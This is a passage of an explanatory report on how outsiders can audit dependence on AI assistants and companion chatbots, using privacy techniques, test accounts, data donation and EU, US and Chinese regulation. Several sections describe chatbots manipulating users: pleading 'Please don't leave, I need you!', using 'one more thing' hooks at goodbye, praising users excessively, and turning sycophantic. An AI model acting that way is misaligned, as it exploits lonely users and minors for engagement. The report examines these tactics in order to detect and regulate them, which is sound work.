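For ε = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14, whatever the size of the group. The table assumes that 0.15% of users are attached to the assistant.

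| Users in the group | Attached users | Typical noise | Noise as a share of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,500 | 14 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 150 | 14 | 9% |
| 2,000 | 3 | 14 | 470% |

The noise hardly matters for the million users, because the number of attached users would vary by about 39 between random samples of that size anyway. In the group of 2,000, the noise is larger than the three real cases about 74% of the time, and the published count could easily be −8 or 15. An auditor could therefore learn the rate for a whole country but not for users of one obscure companion character.

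Repeated questions weaken the privacy guarantee, because the values of ε add up. If the auditor has a total ε of 0.1 and wants 20 separate counts, each gets 0.005, and the typical noise rises to 283, which is 19% of 1,500. She should decide before she starts which few numbers she needs.

Privacy protections distort measures of heavy use most. One person might send 500 messages a day, so a message total would need far more added noise than a count of users. Analysts usually cap each person's contribution, say at 20 messages, but that removes the heavy use the auditor wants to measure. Counting the users who send more than 200 messages a day works better, because each person adds at most 1 to the count.

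Tamkin and colleagues didn't use differential privacy because it is difficult to apply to rich written summaries. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, add noise when grouping conversations and extracting keywords, before a language model writes the summaries. The privacy guarantee holds no matter how many fake conversations an attacker submits, which is why Annamalai and colleagues want formal guarantees instead of layered filters. The noise will probably make results for small groups less precise, as it does with counts.

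### Proving which program ran

In all these methods, the auditor has to trust the company to run the program she approved. A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, reduces the need for that trust. It is a part of a computer whose memory the operator can't read, and the hardware produces signed evidence of which program is running inside.

*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google uses enclaves to study its Recorder app, which transcribes speech on Pixel phones. The phone encrypts a transcript and attaches a list of permitted processing steps. A key service, which also runs in an enclave, releases the decryption key only to those steps. An open language model sorts the transcripts into topics such as reminders or business meetings, and only noisy totals reach Google. The code is public, and a tamper-resistant public log records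 the permitted versions, so outsiders can check that Google runs the code it has published.

This is stronger evidence that conversations stay private than that the company's reported results are honest. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* that the privacy guarantee covers the noisy counting, whatever question the model answers first. The public record therefore doesn't need to include the exact question, which lets developers change it often. But a company could ask the model to find only people who wrote the words "I am addicted", then report that almost no users are dependent. An audit would have to put the question and the classifier in the public record too.

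The operator also decides which data to request, and the system can't prove that the inputs are genuine or complete. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could inject fake inputs, and that the timing of a program or the length of encrypted files may leak information. Their system's privacy guarantee applies to each upload rather than each person. If one person's records arrive in 50 uploads, that person's guarantee is up to 50 times weaker, as measured by ε, so heavy users would be the most exposed. The company should combine each person's records before adding noise.

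### Test accounts

An auditor can avoid reading real users' conversations by writing the user's side herself, as De Freitas and colleagues did when they sent farewells to companion apps. With test accounts, she can see directly what the product does without the company's help.

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to run 1,120 accounts on the social network X for 24 days. The agents followed 14 detailed personas based on census and political survey data. They could react to each post, whereas scripted accounts tend to behave predictably. Accounts with the same persona followed the same instructions even when their profiles gave a different age, gender or location, so differences in what X showed them could be attributed to the profile. Real users differ in too many ways at once for this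 comparison.

Averaged over all personas, these profile details made little difference, but they mattered for particular personas, sometimes in opposite directions. An auditor of an assistant should expect something similar. She could give two accounts the same lonely persona, list one as 19 years old and the other as 55, and compare how the assistant responds when each says goodbye. If it pleads with only the younger user to stay, an average over all her accounts might not show it.

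Accounts that run for weeks in the real app can also record notifications, which the benchmark by Huang and colleagues doesn't cover. Replacing Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge barely changed the benchmark's ranking of the 26 models, although the two judges compared earlier flagged hooks at very different rates. An auditor can therefore trust the ranking of assistants more than their exact scores.

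Test accounts can't become dependent, so they can't show how many people do. They also don't show how many real users resemble the lonely persona. A company that recognised the accounts could remove the hooks from those accounts only, so the auditor needs some evidence from real users for comparison.

### Users who donate their records

Users can supply that evidence by donating copies of their own conversations. Nguyen and colleagues studied transcripts from an earlier survey of 303 users of Replika and Character.AI. Of those users, 167 agreed to donate, but 37 sent only screenshots. Only 63 of the remaining 130 supplied usable timestamps, and half of those histories covered no more than a few hours. The transcripts are detailed, but few could show whether someone who began by using the chatbot as a tool came to confide in it over a year. Nguyen and colleagues analysed the transcripts with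 open models on their own machines, so that no other AI company received them.

People can also donate usage data without any text. In the deactivation study by Zhao and colleagues, 326 of the 442 people who answered the follow-up survey (74%) shared their message counts, session counts and time spent on ChatGPT. That is a higher share than donated conversations in the other study, though the participants and payments differed.

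Neither group of donors represents all users. Someone who is ashamed of what she tells a chatbot, for example, probably won't donate her data. So donations are better for checking a company's figures than for replacing them.

### Whether the records are complete and the classifier honest

A company could pass every privacy check and still mislead the auditor by leaving out the accounts with the heaviest use or tuning its classifier to miss the clearest cases. The auditor can make both harder by combining planted accounts, records that the company has to finalise in advance, and conversations from consenting users.

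The company can use a cryptographic commitment so that it can't later change its records undetected. Each night, it calculates a short fingerprint of every account's record for that day, combines the fingerprints into a single value, and publishes that value. Changing any record would change the value, but nobody can work out the records from it. The company has to mix a secret random number into each fingerprint, because otherwise someone could guess a record such as "0 messages" and test the guess. If the company later shows the auditor one account's record, the auditor can check it against the published value without seeing anyone else's.

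The order of the steps matters:

1. The auditor sets up test accounts and recruits consenting users, without telling the company who they are.
2. The company publishes a commitment to each day's records and classifier labels.
3. At the end of the period, the company calculates the audit figures from those records.
4. Only then does the auditor name her accounts and the consenting users, and the company opens their records.
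5. She compares the records with what the accounts did, and labels the consenting users' conversations again herself.

If she named the accounts earlier, the company could treat them differently. Consenting users should also wait until the fourth step to download their histories, since a sudden batch of downloads would identify them to the company.

Sixty planted accounts are enough to catch a fairly large omission. If the company dropped 5% of accounts at random, the chance that all 60 would remain in the data is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. But a company with something to hide would choose which accounts to drop, so the auditor needs 60 of each kind it might want to lose, such as people who confide in the assistant every night. A legitimate filter for automated accounts may remove some of them, so she should include paid volunteers who type by hand. She also has to subtract her own accounts from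 the results, because 200 planted "attached" users would add 13% to a true count of 1,500.

The company could number every experiment, committing to the plan before the experiment starts and to the results before anyone decides on a launch. Managers could then no longer drop an embarrassing test or improve their reasons afterwards. Planted accounts can also reveal gaps in the launch records. If the auditor's accounts get two distinctly different styles of goodbye in a week for which the log lists no experiment, she has reason to ask whether one was left out. The commitments can't show that the stated reason for a launch was the real one, or that a record was true when the company made it.

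Independent relabelling tests the classifier, but it needs a large sample because attached users are rare. At a rate of 0.15%, a thousand consenting users would include only one or two who are attached, and finding a hundred would take about 67,000. The auditor could instead have the company commit to its labels and then invite a mix of flagged and unflagged users, with the same wording for everyone so that the invitation doesn't reveal anyone's label. Checking whether the flags are right would take fewer users than estimating how many cases the classifier missed, because the missed cases are scattered among a very large number of unflagged users.

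People who consent may differ from those who don't, and the auditor can partly check this without reading anything more. If the classifier flags 0.16% of all users but only 0.08% of those who consented, attached users are probably less likely to consent, and she should be cautious about applying her error rates to everyone. An enclave could also help, in principle, by accepting only records that match the published commitments and running the same classifier on all of them, so that the company couldn't use a more lenient one for users who didn't consent.

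These methods only work on data the company has collected. If it has never surveyed users about failed attempts to cut down their use, it has no answers to commit to or open. The auditor would have to run that survey herself, with people she recruits outside the product, including some who have stopped using it.

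## Who can demand the numbers

Researchers can use test accounts, outside surveys and donated conversations without a company's permission. Most other ways of checking an assistant require that permission, unless somebody can compel the company to cooperate. The European Union has the broadest powers to demand usage data, though they won't apply to ChatGPT until January 2027. US states and China have targeted companion chatbots more directly, but have done less to give outsiders access to the companies' records.

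### Whether EU law covers AI assistants

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has four months to comply. It must then assess and reduce several kinds of risk, including risks to users' physical and mental well-being. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, lists further duties, such as annual independent audits and access to internal data for approved researchers.

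The designation may leave out the conversations that matter most for dependence. ChatGPT qualified because it can search the web, and its 159.1 million search users in the EU are only some of its users there, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, cites Politico's reporting that the designation doesn't cover most of the chatbot's conversations. On that reading, the DSA applies when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but perhaps not when they discuss whom to vote for. It might not cover a message such as "I have nobody else to tell" either, because the user isn't asking for a web search.

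Vermeulen and Lemoine see a possible way to include such conversations. OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and the chat function could count as one. Their case is stronger because ChatGPT can search automatically, so a single conversation can move in and out of search without the user choosing to. But they mention a less encouraging precedent, in which the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service. The Commission hasn't settled the question, and OpenAI has reason to prefer the narrow reading.

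The threshold creates another gap because it depends on how many people use a service, not on how attached they are. A companion app with two million devoted users in the EU would fall far below it. It may be easier to demand data on Meta's AI characters than on a stand-alone companion app, because people talk to the characters on Instagram, which the DSA already covers.

### What regulators and researchers can request

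Article 40 of the DSA (reproduced in *Art. 40 DSA* by the law firm Hannes Snellman) gives the Commission and the regulator in the company's home country access to any data they need to check compliance. They can also make the company explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them. They may use the data only to check compliance and must take account of trade secrets and users' privacy, so the public will usually see their conclusions without the underlying figures.

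*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes for researchers. One covers data that anyone can see in the service's interface, such as public posts. This is useful for studying a social network, but conversations with an assistant are mostly private. The other gives "vetted" researchers access to internal data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. They must also show that they need the data to study risks in the EU or the measures taken against those risks, and commit to publishing their results free of charge.

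The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) has the most useful list of what these researchers can request. It includes individual users' engagement histories, data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests. A researcher could therefore ask how often people returned without a notification, and what happened when the company changed how its assistant says goodbye. The list is in a recital, which explains the law but doesn't itself create duties. Even so, it would make it hard for a company to argue that A/B tests are off limits in principle.

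A company has 15 days to ask for changes to a request. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would seriously endanger its security or confidential information. It then has to propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator has 15 days to decide. The regulation also requires companies to publish catalogues of the data they hold. These needn't be complete, and researchers can ask for data that isn't listed.

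Researchers already use this route to study AI. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, is using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites. Dependence would be harder to study because researchers would need to follow the same people over months and show in their request that such intrusive data were necessary.

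The annual audits are a weaker check than they sound. Olaizola Rosenblat notes that companies choose their own auditors. Article 42 of the DSA requires companies to publish the audit reports and their risk assessments, but lets them remove confidential information first. The auditors also check whether the company has met its legal duties, not whether its users are dependent. Even thorough auditors could conclude that OpenAI had assessed risks to well-being properly without reporting how many people want to use ChatGPT less and can't.

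### The indicators TikTok ignored

The Commission's case against the video app TikTok shows which usage figures a regulator may treat as warnings. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) objects to endless scrolling, videos that play automatically, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It also faults TikTok's risk assessment for disregarding two indicators of compulsive use in particular:

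- how much time minors spend on the app at night
- how often users open the app

The Commission mentions "other potential indicators" without naming them. It based its preliminary view on TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, and answers to its questions, as well as published research and interviews with experts.

Neither indicator proves dependence, but the Commission doesn't need that proof. It accuses TikTok of failing to consider possible signs of compulsive use when the law required the company to assess that risk. That failure is much easier to establish than showing that a company cultivated dependence, and a regulator could apply the same reasoning to an assistant whose maker tracks return rates every day but never examines them as a possible sign of harm.

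The Commission also criticised TikTok's screen-time tools because users can easily dismiss them. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". In July 2026, the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Instagram and Facebook, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*.

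In November 2026, the European Commission made a further preliminary finding, on what TikTok's algorithm selects for. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, including videos about sadness and isolation. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, quotes an official who described the investigation as "addressing a business model" built on engagement. TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments, but the Commission found that it hadn't analysed them properly.

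Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that regulators want TikTok to stop using viewing time to recommend videos and to give more weight to users' explicit preferences. The equivalent for an assistant would be to stop rewarding long sessions. But a thumbs-up is also an explicit preference, and rewarding thumbs-ups helped make OpenAI's HH version sycophantic. A regulator would do better to ask for users' considered views, such as whether they want to spend less time on the assistant.

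TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate". None of the findings against TikTok or Meta is final, and TikTok could still persuade the Commission to change its view. If it fails, it faces a fine of up to 6% of its annual revenue.

### What US states ask of companion chatbots

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. A general-purpose assistant may fall under it, depending on how a court reads the definition. Operators must publish their procedures for responding to suicidal users and, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break.

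From July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services, and describe their procedures. The office will publish the data. The count is hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users are in distress, that the chatbot has become better at recognising distress, or just that it has more users. It also doesn't capture people who depend on the app but aren't suicidal.

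Earlier drafts of SB 243 would also have required operators to undergo regular third-party audits and to take steps against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to increase engagement. Legislators removed both provisions before passing the bill. Users injured by a violation can still sue, and a lawsuit could bring out internal records, but only after someone has been harmed and found a lawyer.

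Washington State's HB 2225, passed in 2026, defines manipulative engagement in detail. For minors, it covers prompting the user to return for emotional support, praising them excessively to prolong use, and encouraging them to rely exclusively on the chatbot. It also covers pretending to feel lonely or abandoned when the user wants to leave, as in "Please don't leave, I need you!" The more effective "one more thing" hook expresses no distress, so it fits the definition less well. The law bans this conduct but doesn't require operators to report how often their chatbots engage in it. An investigator could use test accounts to look for violations.

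### Orders from the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can order companies to answer detailed questions without first accusing them of breaking the law. In September 2025, it sent such orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies (the maker of Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from user engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. The inquiry focused on children and teenagers.

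These questions come closer to an audit of dependence than anything in SB 243, because the answers could include the metrics that teams had to raise and the welfare tests they ran. But the answers go to the FTC, which may publish a report and must by law leave out trade secrets. Its earlier study of social media and video services took almost four years, from orders in December 2020 to a report in September 2024. A chatbot study that took as long would appear in mid-2029, and by then the companies would have replaced the models it described many times.

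### China's duty to monitor dependence

China's internet regulator proposed the most direct duty in its draft rules on human-like AI services, published in December 2025. Providers would have to be able to assess users' emotions and how dependent they are on the service, and to intervene when they found signs of addiction. They would have to remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use. The draft would also bar them from making it a design goal to replace social contact or induce addiction.

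Under the draft rules, a provider with at least a million registered users, or 100,000 monthly users, would have to send the provincial regulator a safety assessment. The assessment would cover matters such as how long people use the service and how the provider identifies users at high risk. Draft rules often change before a regulator adopts them.

A duty to measure dependence would make companies look for it if they don't already. It would also require them to monitor their users' emotional lives closely and have that information ready when the state asked for it. The draft did not provide for publishing the results, so outsiders could not have checked whether a provider's definition of dependence was sensible.

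### What lawsuits bring out

In US lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. These documents can include information that regulators' forms seldom cover, such as the goals managers set and the results they decided not to act on. Courts often keep the documents sealed, so the public may learn what is in them only when a judge releases them or someone discloses them by mistake.

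In October 2024, journalists found that they could read passages Kentucky had meant to black out in its complaint against TikTok, and NPR reported them. TikTok had tested a tool that prompted teenagers after 60 minutes of use, and their average daily use fell only from about 108.5 minutes to 107. According to the complaint, the company judged the tool by whether press coverage of it improved public trust, and a project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." TikTok responded that the complaint quoted selectively and took old documents out of context.

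Together, the goal and the fall of 1.5 minutes suggest that TikTok may not have counted the result as a failure. An auditor who saw only the A/B test would have seen what looked like a failed attempt to help users.

Discovery can also uncover a study that a company dropped. Court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025 describe a 2020 Meta project in which people stopped using Facebook for a week and then reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The filings allege that Meta abandoned the research because of the results. Meta's spokesman said the company stopped it because the method was flawed. The October 2026 suits by eight state attorneys general against OpenAI could uncover similar records about an assistant, if the company ran such studies.

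### The auditors six companies agreed to hire

Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due at the end of January 2027. Until they are published, nobody can tell whether the auditors will look at user dependence. An auditor checking controls on dangerous capabilities might never ask to see a return rate. The commitments are voluntary, and the makers of Character.AI and Replika aren't among the six companies.

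### Trade secrets and privacy

Companies have reason to worry about disclosure, because a list of every A/B test and its result would show competitors which ideas worked and save them months of experiments. The DSA therefore lets companies object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, but the European Commission states in its regulation that commercial considerations shouldn't lead to automatic refusal. Such considerations are a reason to change how researchers get access, for example by having them work in a secure environment that the data never leave. The regulator must also publish an overview of each request, so outsiders can at least see what researchers asked for.

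Disputes over what counts as secret will continue. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT across 31 markets in August 2026, and advertisers can supply "context hints" that help determine which conversations their advertisements appear beside. Olaizola Rosenblat argues that OpenAI should publish these hints in the advertising archive that the DSA requires, because they would show whether advertisers can ask to appear beside conversations about users' health or relationships. OpenAI may reply that the requirement does not cover the hints because they describe topics, not groups of people. This dispute is relevant to dependence because advertising gives a company another reason to want long, intimate conversations.

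The privacy objection is strongest against requests for conversation text. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a US court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost all of them had nothing to do with the case. Removing names doesn't make a conversation about someone's divorce anonymous, so the privacy objection deserves some weight there. But it has little force against requests for launch records or totals. A company that refuses to release any figures on privacy grounds should have to explain what each figure would reveal about a person.

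### Matching powers to measures

The table takes the five measures that an auditor of dependence needs and gives the best available route to each.

| Measure | Best route to it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Returns without a notification | DSA requests for engagement histories | Possibly ChatGPT's ordinary conversations, and companion apps below the threshold |
| Wrong answers accepted | DSA requests for test results | Any duty to run tests with known errors |
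| Enjoyment, urge to use, regret and failed attempts to cut down | DSA requests for existing surveys, or new surveys by outsiders | Any duty in the EU or US to ask users these questions |
| Hooks at goodbye, and the effect of removing them | Test accounts for the hooks, DSA requests for the experiments | Any duty to report how often hooks occur |
| Launch decisions and the reasons for them | Requests by the Commission, and lawsuits | A reliable route for researchers, since the EU's list covers A/B results but not managers' reasons |

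A DSA request can't produce data that a company never collected, but the TikTok case may push companies to collect more. If the Commission's finding stands, a company that overlooks signs of compulsive use when assessing risks to well-being could be in breach for that reason alone. The Commission could apply the same standard to OpenAI's first risk assessment for ChatGPT under the new duties, if it decides that the law covers the chat as well as the search.
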